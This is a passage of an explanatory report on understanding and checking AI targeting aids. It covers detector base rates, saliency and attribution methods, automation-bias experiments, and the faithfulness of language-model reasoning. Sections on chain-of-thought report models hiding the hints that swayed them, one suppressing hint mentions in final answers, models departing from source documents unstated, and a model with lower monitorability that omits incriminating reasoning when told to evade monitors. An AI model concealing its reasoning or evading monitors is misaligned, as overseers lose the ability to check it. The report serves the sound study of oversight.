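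The share of correct flags depends heavily on where the army is looking. If 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles were launchers, as might happen near a missile base, 83 percent of the flags would be right. If there were only 10, the figure would be 4 percent. A given vehicle might look identical in all three places and get the same confidence score in each.

In practice nobody knows how many launchers there are. Staff can work around this by checking a sample of past flags from the same area and counting how many were right, provided the enemy hasn't changed its behaviour since.

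Suppose the army also has a radio receiver that listens for the signals launcher crews use. It confirms 80 percent of the true flags and, because other units sometimes transmit nearby, 10 percent of the false ones. Its mistakes don't depend on what the vehicles look like.

| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Share that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | 198 | 31% |
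| Flagged, and confirmed by the receiver | 72 | about 20 | 78% |
| Flagged, and "confirmed" by a source that repeats the detector's data | 90 | 198 | 31% |

Confirmation multiplies the odds by 80 ÷ 10, or 8, so odds of 90 to 198 become 720 to 198, a probability of 78 percent. But 18 launchers the detector found go unconfirmed.

As with the weapon stores, a second source adds no evidence if it repeats the first one's data. The repetition may be hard to notice when the second source is a symbol on a shared map or a language model's summary of the detector's report. Maven takes in 179 data feeds, according to the figure Manson gave Bateman, but that total doesn't show how many are independent.

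Partial overlap is harder to spot. Suppose the second source is another company's detector working from a different drone. Feldman and colleagues warn that developers often adapt the same few public models, and that adapting a model changes only a small part of the network, so the original's weaknesses probably remain. If both detectors mistake fuel tankers for launchers, the second might confirm half of the false flags instead of a tenth. It would then confirm 72 true flags and 99 false ones, so only 42 percent of confirmed flags would be right. An operator who didn't know that both detectors were adapted from the same model would assume 78 percent were right.

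Raising the detector's cut-off might work as well as adding the receiver. If the stricter setting found 70 launchers and wrongly flagged 20 other vehicles, 78 percent of flags would again be right. But this works only if flags with higher scores are wrong less often, and in the Air Force's test the scores were badly misleading when the pictures were unfamiliar. The receiver would still help in that case, because it doesn't use the pictures.

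Whitworth told Defense One that distinguishing combatants from non-combatants requires "layers" and that his agency always looks for corroboration before it claims positive identification. The calculation supports this approach, as long as the layers don't share a source. Checking whether they do takes time, and Manson thinks the pace of the process is eroding the ability to cross-check, according to GZERO Media.

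### Two answers about one vehicle

Suppose the detector flags a vehicle at the edge of a wood as a launcher, with 91 percent confidence, and a member of the validation board asks the operator why. One operator might reply:

"The system identified it as a launcher with 91 percent confidence. It finds nine launchers out of ten, so it's very reliable. The intelligence summary also calls it a launcher, and it's at the top of the priority list."

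This answer fails the comprehension test, although every statement about the system's output may be true. The operator could give it for any high-scoring launcher flag, because it contains nothing about this vehicle except the score. "Nine out of ten" is the share of launchers the detector finds, but only about three in ten of its flags are correct. The summary and the priority list both took the label from the detector, so the operator has counted one source three times.

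Another operator might reply:

"The system flagged this vehicle from one drone picture, taken from the side at 6.40 this morning in clear weather, the kind the developers trained it on. It reacts to a long tube on a vehicle with four axles, and you can see both here. It also flags fuel tankers, and only about three in ten of its flags in this district have been right. At 6.50 our receiver picked up a launcher crew's signal from the same spot. The receiver doesn't use the drone's pictures, and when the two agree they've been right about eight times in ten. I don't know whether the vehicle has moved since, or whether there are civilians in the wood."

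This answer passes because it gives the source and age of the inputs, names features that a colleague can look for in the picture, and identifies the most likely innocent explanation. It also explains why the receiver counts as separate evidence. The operator may still be wrong, since two in ten such vehicles are not launchers. The board must decide whether eight in ten is enough and whether an attack would be lawful.

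An operator can also pass by advising against the target. If the receiver had been working but picked up nothing, the flag would belong with the 196 flags the receiver did not confirm, of which only 18 were launchers. The operator could explain this, put the chance of a launcher at about one in eleven, and reject the recommendation despite its 91 percent.

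## Whether machine-generated explanations give the real reason

The operator who passed the test in the launcher example knew that the detector reacts to a long tube on a vehicle with four axles. Testers could have established that in advance. Some software can also display a reason beside each flag, and an operator could answer the board by reading it aloud. That would literally answer Singh's question, but it would help the board only if the displayed reason was the real reason for the flag.

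A faithful explanation reports what produced the output. For language models, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets four conditions: the stated reasons must have played a causal part, the output must have depended on them, and the account must be complete and sound. Nobody can look up a network's true reasons, so researchers usually test something easier. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. If the system flagged an image because of the tube, it should no longer flag the image when someone paints the tube out.

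Some models, such as the two-weight version of Christo's rating, need no separate explanation. Mohan (2022), in *Managing Expectations*, a brief on explainable AI in the military, distinguishes models simple enough to understand directly from methods that add an explanation to a finished model. An image detector's explanation comes from a second calculation, which can be wrong even when the detector is right. Mohan notes that the simple models tend to perform worse, which is why armies mostly have to deal with added explanations.

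### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of a picture that mattered most to the output. The simplest kind uses gradients. For each pixel, the software calculates how much the launcher score would change if that pixel changed slightly, and colours the pixel according to the result.

A heat map shows where the detector was sensitive but not what it recognised there. We would expect heat on the tube from a detector that recognises launch tubes, but also from one that reacts to any long straight edge. Mohan mentions a classifier that identified horses by the watermarks and copyright tags on the photographs. Heat over a tag might have exposed this. But if the heat covers the whole horse, the viewer can't tell whether the classifier relied on the tail, the hooves or the outline.

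Some heat maps barely depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and redrew the map each time. A map that reflects what the network has learned should degrade as the weights are replaced. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks got more than 95 percent of their training examples right by memorising them but could only guess at new pictures, so their maps should have looked different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

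Plain gradients and a method named GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, producing almost the same map for a ruined network as for a working one. Maps from two other methods still showed a recognisable bird after the researchers had randomised several layers, although the values marking what counted for or against the label no longer matched those in the original map. The failed maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. A highlighted outline of a launcher could therefore impress a validation board without containing any information about the network that detected the launcher.

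Later work made it less clear which methods pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the pictures used in the test. When the researchers built tasks in which one known object determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both kinds of test to object detectors, which are closer to targeting software than the original classifiers. A supplier who offers heat maps with a detector should probably have to run such tests on that detector, with pictures like the ones it will process.

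Even a pass shows only that the map depends on the network, not that it would reveal a false cue, such as the muddy fields in a tank detector's training pictures. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting cues. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training pictures with a particular label. If adding the cue to other pictures switched a model to that label more than 85 percent of the time, they counted the model as relying on the cue, and so knew the right explanation for its output.

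The researchers then measured how closely each heat map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the cue. Identical maps score 1, and anything above 0.75 counts as high similarity. For the tag on the hand X-rays, four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so they found it. But maps of tagged X-rays from models that ignored the tag still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same ideal, and the equivalent maps for the dog photographs reached 0.81. Highlighting on the tag was therefore poor evidence that a model was using it. No method reliably detected the blurred background. In a trial with 200 people, those not warned about possible cues did not conclusively reject the faulty models, whichever explanation they saw.

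*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some of these methods may detect unknown cues after all. It also notes that researchers have no agreed way to compare explanation methods, and proposes its own measure. For a targeting system, the kind of cue probably matters most. Mud occupies a particular part of the picture, so testers who suspect it can check whether the heat map highlights that part. Haze in every training picture of a launcher would be more like the blur, and a heat map might never draw attention to it.

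### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the score. One well-known method, LIME, makes small changes to the inputs and fits a simple formula that predicts how the model responds to them. Another, SHAP, approximates the Shapley value, a way of dividing the score among the inputs that is easy to calculate by hand when there are only three.

In a new toy version of Christo's rating, everyone starts at 1. Calls to soldiers, journeys near a base and soldiers among online contacts each add 1 point, and having both the calls and the journeys adds 3 more. Christo has all three, so his rating is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 7.

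To find the Shapley value, we add the inputs in every possible order and average what each one contributes when it is added. The contacts always add 1. The calls add 1 if they come before the journeys and 4 if they come after, because adding them second also adds the bonus. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the calls get 2.5. By the same reasoning, the journeys also get 2.5.

| Input | Share of the rating | Rating without it |
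|---|---|---|
| Calls to soldiers | 2.5 | 3 |
| Journeys near a base | 2.5 | 3 |
| Soldiers among online contacts | 1 | 6 |

The shares add up correctly (2.5 + 2.5 + 1, plus the starting point, makes 7), but an analyst could easily misread them. The analyst might subtract 2.5 for the calls and conclude that Christo would score 4.5 without them, when he would score 3. A worse mistake would be to ignore the contacts because they have the smallest share. Without the contacts Christo scores 6, which is below the cut-off for membership, so he would come off the list if the online accounts belong to another man of the same name.

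The shares also depend on whom Christo is compared with, which somebody has to choose. The table compares him with a person who has none of the three clues. If the software instead compares him with other phone repairers, who also make calls to soldiers but don't travel near the base, the calls get 0, the journeys get 4 and the contacts still get 1. Both sets of shares accurately reflect the formula, whether or not the formula is right about the town. An analyst who doesn't know which comparison the software used can't say much about why Christo stands out.

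### Removing an input and running the system again

A counterfactual explanation identifies an input without which the system would not have raised the flag. The most reliable way to find one is to change the input, run the system again and see whether it still raises the flag. This tests the model itself rather than a second model's account of it.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used this approach on language models. In one case, a model explaining a short program said that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9, when it returned numbers from 2 to 11. The names of the function's two parameters, "max" and "min", had misled the model, though the error looks like bad arithmetic. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

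For each odd behaviour, an investigating model ran 5 to 15 such experiments, at a total cost of about one or two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured results as reliable. They expect many of the written explanations based on those results to be partly wrong or to miss something important.

The researchers also tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity could replace the experiments. Another AI model read a transcript and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. None of the three tools tested improved its predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but in cases where the feature did cause the behaviour, one tool's output included that causal link only 0.6 percent of the time. The main tests covered two open models, and similar tools had helped in earlier studies where researchers had trained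 the odd behaviour into a model. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that looking inside a network will show an operator why it produced a flag.

Reruns can mislead too. Suppose a detector flags a vehicle if it sees either a long tube or a support truck beside it, and this vehicle has both. Removing the tube doesn't change the result, so a tester might wrongly conclude that the tube is irrelevant. Edits can also change more than intended. Painting out a truck leaves a smooth patch that the detector may react to. Language models sometimes change their output after trivial rewording, as when the heroine of a story changed from Sarah to Anna, so a single rerun is not enough. Karvonen and colleagues took 30 responses each time.

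If a language model writes that it would have ranked the vehicle lower without the radio report, that is an untested prediction. Staff can test it by removing the report and asking the model to rank the vehicle again several times.

### A language model's written reasons

A language model writes its reasons the same way it writes any other text. Many recent models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This process does not guarantee that the written steps determined the answer.

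Researchers usually test whether a model's explanation gives the real reason for its answer by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly made the difference, so a faithful explanation should mention it. Chen and colleagues tried this with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). As Young reports their results in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The models' unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than their faithful ones, so an operator shouldn't take detail as a sign that an explanation is faithful.

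Young repeated the experiment with 12 openly available models and 498 questions, in 41,832 runs. All the hints pointed to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models, and model size made little difference.

Models acknowledged some kinds of hint much more often than others. They acknowledged a hint presented as coming from a stolen answer key 79.4 percent of the time, compared with 53.9 percent for a hint that a Stanford professor favoured the answer and 35.5 percent for a hint that the model itself had given that answer before. In a target file, the closest equivalents of the last two might be a note that the brigade commander thinks the vehicle is a launcher and last week's assessment by the same software. Either could sway the model, and its rationale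 might then discuss only the vehicle's tube and axles.

These percentages are rough. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study and 39 percent in Chen and colleagues' study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier study, and that he used broader criteria for an acknowledgement. Classifying his results a second way raised the overall figure from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. But both studies found many cases in which a hint changed the answer and the reasoning didn't mention it.

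Which text the operator can read also matters. By a rough keyword count, Young's models mentioned the hint in their working about 87.5 percent of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6 percent of the time. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in its working 93 percent of the time and never in its final answer. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, though some final answers may be too short to mention the hint. Either way, a screen that shows operators only the final answer would hide most mentions of the hint.

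Models can give unfaithful explanations even when, as in real files, no hints have been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested for this, for instance by checking whether a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues plausibly for it each time. Models that write out their working did better but were not entirely faithful. Staff could run the same check by asking whether vehicle A is a greater threat than vehicle B and then, in a fresh session, whether B is a greater threat than A. If the model says yes both times, its reasons for either answer deserve very little trust.

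*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A model may need written reasoning for a long calculation of flight times and fuel. It probably doesn't need it to label a vehicle a launcher, because it may choose the label immediately and write the argument afterwards.

A buyer can't easily look up how a given model performs on faithfulness tests. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of them, and that Anthropic and OpenAI report some but use different methods. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness may not improve it on others.

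Newer models aren't necessarily better in this respect. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect what a model is doing from its written reasoning, which is related to faithfulness but not the same. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more detailed system card, which calls the decrease "substantial". OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and OpenAI saw no sign of messages concealed in ordinary text. It also judged Astra better aligned overall than its predecessor.

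This shows that a more capable model can give a reader less insight into its reasoning, although none of it was a test of targeting. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning steps at all.

### Evidence trails and rationales

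A rationale is an account of how the system supposedly reached its output. An evidence trail is a list of the items behind a recommendation, such as pictures, radio logs and reports, each with its source and time. Software often mixes the two, but they differ in what an operator can check. For example, an operator can open a radio log from 6.50 and see whether it contains a launcher crew's signal, but has no way to check from a desk whether the system gave that signal the most weight.

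*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for the Brazilian armed forces in which every recommendation must come with a justification that staff can trace to the sources consulted. It also proposes measuring the share of recommendations that arrive with a complete chain of evidence. Nobody has yet built a prototype. The measure would also need a check on relevance, because a system could attach genuine documents that had little to do with its recommendation.

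A link doesn't guarantee that the text beside it matches the source either. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes experiments in which models were told to stay faithful to a source document but sometimes overrode it. In 65.1 percent of Claude's reasoning chains on the documents most likely to provoke this, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. On safety and social topics the figure was 96.7 percent. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the document without mentioning it. DeepSeek-V3 did much better, with 81.3 percent of its chains classed as faithful. Claude's reasoning looked responsible, so a reader who hadn't seen the original instruction would have had no reason to object. An intelligence report full of enemy claims might provoke similar behaviour.

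Whether a rationale is faithful does not determine whether the target is lawful. If the software attributes a flag to truck traffic when the community centre's new roof caused it, the rationale is false, but the patrol's photographs of rockets may still justify an attack. If trucks did cause the flag but were only delivering food, the rationale is faithful and an attack would be unlawful. Young makes the same point about his multiple-choice questions, where an explanation that omits what influenced the model's answer is unfaithful whether or not the answer is right. He also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

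The board therefore needs the evidence trail more than the machine's rationale. But the trail, like a summary, can omit the only report that identifies a building as a clinic, so the operator also has to search for contrary evidence outside it.

### What an operator can infer

The best case for machine-generated explanations is that they can expose a wrong or missing input, even if they aren't completely faithful. If a rationale places the nearest school 40 kilometres away and the operator knows of one across the road, the operator has found an error that needs correcting, whether or not the distance affected the output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* goes further and argues that language models' explanations of themselves help observers predict the models' behaviour. This is compatible with the negative result of Karvonen and colleagues, who tested tools that read internal activity,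 not the models' own explanations.

An explanation is usually more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If a heatmap highlights the mud instead of the tank, staff should look again, and a false alarm will only take up some of their time. A heatmap that highlights the tank adds very little to the case for an attack. The entries below assume that testers have already checked the explanation method on the system in question.

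| Method | What the operator may infer | What doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Which part of the picture affected the output | That the detector recognised the object there |
| Feature attribution | Which inputs contributed to the score, against a stated comparison | That inputs with small shares don't matter |
| Counterfactual, with repeated reruns | That this input made a difference in this case | That it was the only cause, or is good evidence |
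| Links to sources | What the sources contain, once someone has opened them | That the system relied on them, or that the list is complete |
| Written rationale | Which claims to check | That those claims produced the output |

Missing inputs are harder to spot than wrong ones, because the operator has to know something the system doesn't. Preece and Cerutti (2019), in *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, want military systems to have "tellability" as well as explainability, meaning that people can give the machine relevant facts, often from their experience of the area. An analyst who knows that Christo repairs phones would notice that the list of calls, journeys and contacts contains nothing about his work. If the model can use occupation, the analyst can add it and rerun the rating. If it can't, the rating will stay at 7, and the analyst has to write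 the fact into the target folder so that the board sees it beside the number.

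## What experiments show about understanding and error detection

An analyst who knows that Christo repairs phones has a reason to doubt his rating. The comprehension test likewise assumes that people who understand a system reject its mistakes more often than people who don't. For more than twenty years, psychologists have tested this assumption by giving some volunteers more information about a machine than others, letting the machine make mistakes, and counting how often each group follows it. The results are mixed. In several experiments, the extra information made people more likely to follow the machine when it was wrong.

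### Rejecting more flags, or the right ones

Researchers in this field use "misuse" to mean relying on a machine too much and "disuse" to mean relying on it too little. An operator can easily reduce one by increasing the other.

The table shows how three invented operators might handle the 288 vehicles that the detector flagged as launchers, only 90 of which were launchers.

| Operator | Launchers accepted (of 90) | Other vehicles accepted (of 198) | Share of accepted vehicles that are launchers |
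|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting: accepts 90% of both | 81 | 178 | 31% |
| Sceptical: accepts 50% of both | 45 | 99 | 31% |
| Discriminating: accepts 80% of launchers, 20% of others | 72 | 40 | 64% |

The sceptical operator rejects 99 of the detector's mistakes and the trusting one rejects only 20, but the sceptic also rejects 45 real launchers. The vehicles the sceptic accepts are no more likely to be launchers than the flagged vehicles as a whole. Fewer harmless vehicles go forward, which matters a great deal to the people in them, but an army could achieve the same by deleting half the flags at random. A researcher who counted only the rejected mistakes would therefore overestimate how well scepticism works.

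The comprehension test is worthwhile only if it produces something like the third operator. Knowledge of the system must therefore help people tell its good flags from its bad ones, which a general reminder that software makes mistakes cannot do.

### Camouflaged soldiers and unmanned vehicles

In an early study, *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 91 college students looked at 226 slides of Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma, and decided whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. Some of them had an automated aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. Misuse was about twice as common as disuse (27 percent against 13) regardless of the aid's reliability, though one might have expected the students to be much warier of an aid that was wrong 40 percent of the time.

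In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) used the same kind of slides in three studies with students at Cameron University. The students first assumed that the aid was trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Students who had learned why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, including when that reliance was unwarranted.

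This result is awkward for Singh, because what she calls a shortcoming is the reason an aid might err. The explanation did stop people from abandoning a good aid after a single visible mistake. But it seems to have worked by making mistakes look excusable, whether the aid was good or poor. An operator who has heard that the software confuses shovels with rifles might similarly treat the next error as the familiar shovel problem and keep trusting everything else.

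Telling people how often the aid is right seems to work better. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, simulated a device that helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side by checking whether a target carries a working transponder. If the device gets no reply, it can report only "unknown", because the target might be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. The researchers varied the device's reliability for all 24 participants but told only half of them what it was. Those who were told adjusted their readiness to treat targets as hostile more appropriately as the reliability changed.

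Participants who trusted the device more also relied on it more, but their beliefs about its reliability did not predict their reliance. The study had only 24 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest link between belief and reliance. Other experiments in which operators saw how likely an alarm was to be correct have given inconsistent results, and in some of them operators did not use the information.

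The most encouraging military result comes from a study of planning rather than targeting. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked participants to direct unmanned vehicles using a software agent that proposed a first-choice plan and a backup for each mission. The first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Participants performed better when the display showed the agent's reasoning as well as its plan, and better still when it added the agent's predictions and uncertainty. They also trusted the agent more, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload.

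This result probably differs from the Fort Sill result because participants who had read the commander's intent could see that the agent's reasoning had left something out. The Fort Sill students knew why the aid sometimes failed, but the explanation was the same for every slide, so they still had to decide whether the aid had failed on the one in front of them.

### Advice from a machine that was guessing

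In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants to play the operator of an armed drone and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, so its advice was worthless. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

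The first experiment took place in a laboratory with a university sample, and the second online with a larger and more varied one.

| | Experiment 1 (135 people) | Experiment 2 (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final identification correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Identification reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
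| Decision about firing reversed after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In the second experiment, people who heard the robot disagree ended up less accurate than chance, even though it had told them at the start that it could be wrong. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed their identifications 65.1 percent of the time even when the adviser was a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. Those who thought the robot more intelligent deferred to it more often. In the second experiment, participants rated its skill at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, although they had some skill and the robot had none.

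When the robot happened to agree with them, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale. An operator who feels surer because the software agrees may therefore be no more likely to be right.

Participants were less likely to abandon a correct first answer than an incorrect one, and less likely to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Many researchers recommend making people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. The task already required this, and most participants still switched. Perhaps the safeguard works better when people can go back to the evidence. In this task the symbol was no longer visible, and participants had only a memory they didn't trust. Those who kept their first answer had started at about 66 points of confidence, and those who switched had started at about 49.

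None of the participants could have passed Singh's test. They had no explanation of how the robot reached its answers, no record of its accuracy, and no way to learn after each round whether they or the robot had been right. The experiment therefore shows how readily people defer to a system they understand nothing about, but not whether understanding it would have helped.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system. They also measured how much each person knew about AI and had used it. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge showed the most automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most knowledge. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people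 with a small amount of skill overestimate it.

If the same holds for operators, a short introductory course could be worse than none. But this finding concerns knowledge of AI in general, and someone can know a lot about neural networks without knowing that a particular detector fails in snow. The researchers also measured people's background rather than assigning it, so people with long experience with AI may differ from the others in ways unrelated to what they know.

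Long experience with a system may also offer protection. Wood's comparison with a dog handler suggested that operators learn to read a machine by working with it. For *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work with an adviser for three months in a command-and-control exercise that included validating targets. The adviser was a talking robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced an imaginary wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians.

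After each cadet had chosen, the adviser recommended minimising the total number of deaths, which in this scenario meant giving up the civilians. The adviser offered no new facts, but 30 of the 62 changed their answers, in almost identical proportions for the robot and the human adviser. The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of those 30 changed again, 16 of them back to their original answers.

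The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study cannot show whether the cadets would have caught a factual error. It also had no group that reconsidered without advice, and some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. The study does suggest that three months of working together did not make people hard to persuade. The influence also had little to do with the adviser being a machine. Awe of computers is therefore not the whole problem, and a staff officer's recommendation may be just as hard to resist.

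People can also keep following an AI's advice after they stop receiving it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, volunteers classified images with help from an AI that consistently got one type of image wrong. When the researchers took the AI away, people who had used it kept making its mistake, even on ambiguous images where the AI had not misled them before. If the same happens in targeting, an analyst who has spent months with a detector that mistakes fuel tankers for launchers may start making that mistake without it. A second look by that analyst with the software switched off would then not give the validation board an independent opinion.

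### Explanations in civilian tasks

Most experiments on explanations come from outside the armed forces. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so a good division of labour should beat either one alone. People judged whether beer and book reviews were positive and answered questions from the American law school admission test. They improved when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, but did not improve further when explanations were added. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, which moved them towards the trusting operator in the table above.

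In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) reviews similar findings. He reports that many participants hardly engage with explanations at all. In one study by his own group, expert board-game players received recommendations from an AI assistant. Many ignored both the recommendations and the reasons for them, and their play did not improve by a statistically significant amount. Miller also cites several experiments in which explanations did help.

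Buçinca and colleagues asked volunteers to plan healthy meals with an AI's help and tested three ways of making them think harder, such as requiring a decision before the AI's recommendation appeared. These methods reduced over-reliance slightly compared with ordinary explanations, mainly by helping people disregard bad advice. Overall task performance did not differ significantly, and participants liked the forcing methods least. An army that chose an interface based on its analysts' preferences might well choose the one that does least to prevent over-reliance.

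*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses came mostly in tasks where someone had to choose between options, which is fairly similar to reviewing targets. Showing an explanation or the AI's confidence made no reliable difference to the result.

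In the pooled figures, people and AI together tended to beat either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A plausible reason is that someone who is good at a task can also tell when advice about it is bad. An operator who can recognise a launcher unaided can correct the detector, while one who can't will sometimes overrule it when it is right. On this evidence, an army that wants its operators to catch errors should worry at least as much about their knowledge of vehicles as about their knowledge of the software.

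All of these experiments used older AI, usually a classifier with a short explanation attached. Language models write much more persuasively. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when given the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the wording to reflect the model's actual confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

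In that last result, the same model, on the same questions, could mislead or inform people depending on whether its tone matched its reliability, so explanation itself isn't the problem. In a targeting system, someone would have to check the model's tone against its actual results, as with any confidence score.

### How to measure comprehension

Whether understanding helps depends partly on how researchers define understanding. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) surveys 100 user studies and describes an existing scheme that distinguishes how good an explanation is, how satisfied the user is with it, what picture of the system the user forms, and how well the user then performs. A system can give good explanations that satisfy users but still leave them with a poor picture of how it works and performing badly.

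The easiest method is self-report, in which an analyst rates a statement such as "I understand how the system works" on a scale of one to seven. People tend to overrate their understanding. Miller cites one study in which people who engaged with explanations became overconfident about how well they understood them, and another in which explanations with no useful information had a similar effect.

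Singh's test uses free explanation, in which a person describes the system in their own words and somebody else grades the answer. It catches people who have nothing to say, but a grader may reward vocabulary and confidence. Most people can also give a respectable reason for almost any choice. When Tossell and colleagues asked the cadets to explain the decisions they made after each piece of advice, the cadets cited outcomes, the duty to protect, trust in their teammate and their own values. Such reasons could justify either recommendation, so a grader who read only one answer could not tell how easily the cadet might change it.

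Understanding is harder to fake on a prediction test, in which the researcher describes a new case and asks what the system will do with it. Suppose Christo's rating comes from the simple formula used earlier, which starts at 1 and adds half a point for each call to a soldier and a full point for each journey near a base. An analyst might describe it fluently and accurately: "It looks at contact with soldiers and movement near the base, and it counts seven or more as membership." But if the researcher then describes a resident with two calls and five journeys, the analyst may well say that two calls are far too few. The formula gives 1 + 1 + 5 = 7, so the system would count this resident as a member of the opposing army.

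The analyst knew which inputs mattered but not how much. Conversely, a colleague who has seen several hundred ratings might guess this one correctly by feel but be unable to say how. The analyst would pass Singh's test and the colleague would fail it, although the colleague would probably be quicker to notice a rating that was unusual for the system.

Neither of them has yet shown that they can detect an error. Predicting that the resident will score seven is different from knowing whether the resident belongs to the army. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein et al., 2021) found that people's ability to predict a model's output and their ability to detect its errors can even move in opposite directions. In a series of experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a pricing model.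 The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, and only some participants could see how it turned those features into a price.

People who could see the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but no more inclined to follow it. When the model was badly wrong about an unusual apartment, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, they corrected it less than people who couldn't see how it worked. The researchers suspect that the screen showed too much information. Participants who were busy following the arithmetic perhaps paid less attention to how odd the apartment was.

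Something similar could happen to an operator who follows, step by step, how six calls and three journeys add up to seven. The sum is correct, and checking it feels like checking the target. But nothing in the sum would prompt the operator to ask whether phone repairers in the town make a lot of calls to soldiers.

An army that adopted the comprehension test could therefore grade more than the explanation. It could have operators predict the system's output on new cases. It could also slip known mistakes and known correct flags into their ordinary work and count how many of each they accept. Airports already do something like this when software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. The count would measure error detection directly and reveal any operator who passes by rejecting everything.

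### Evidence without a recommendation

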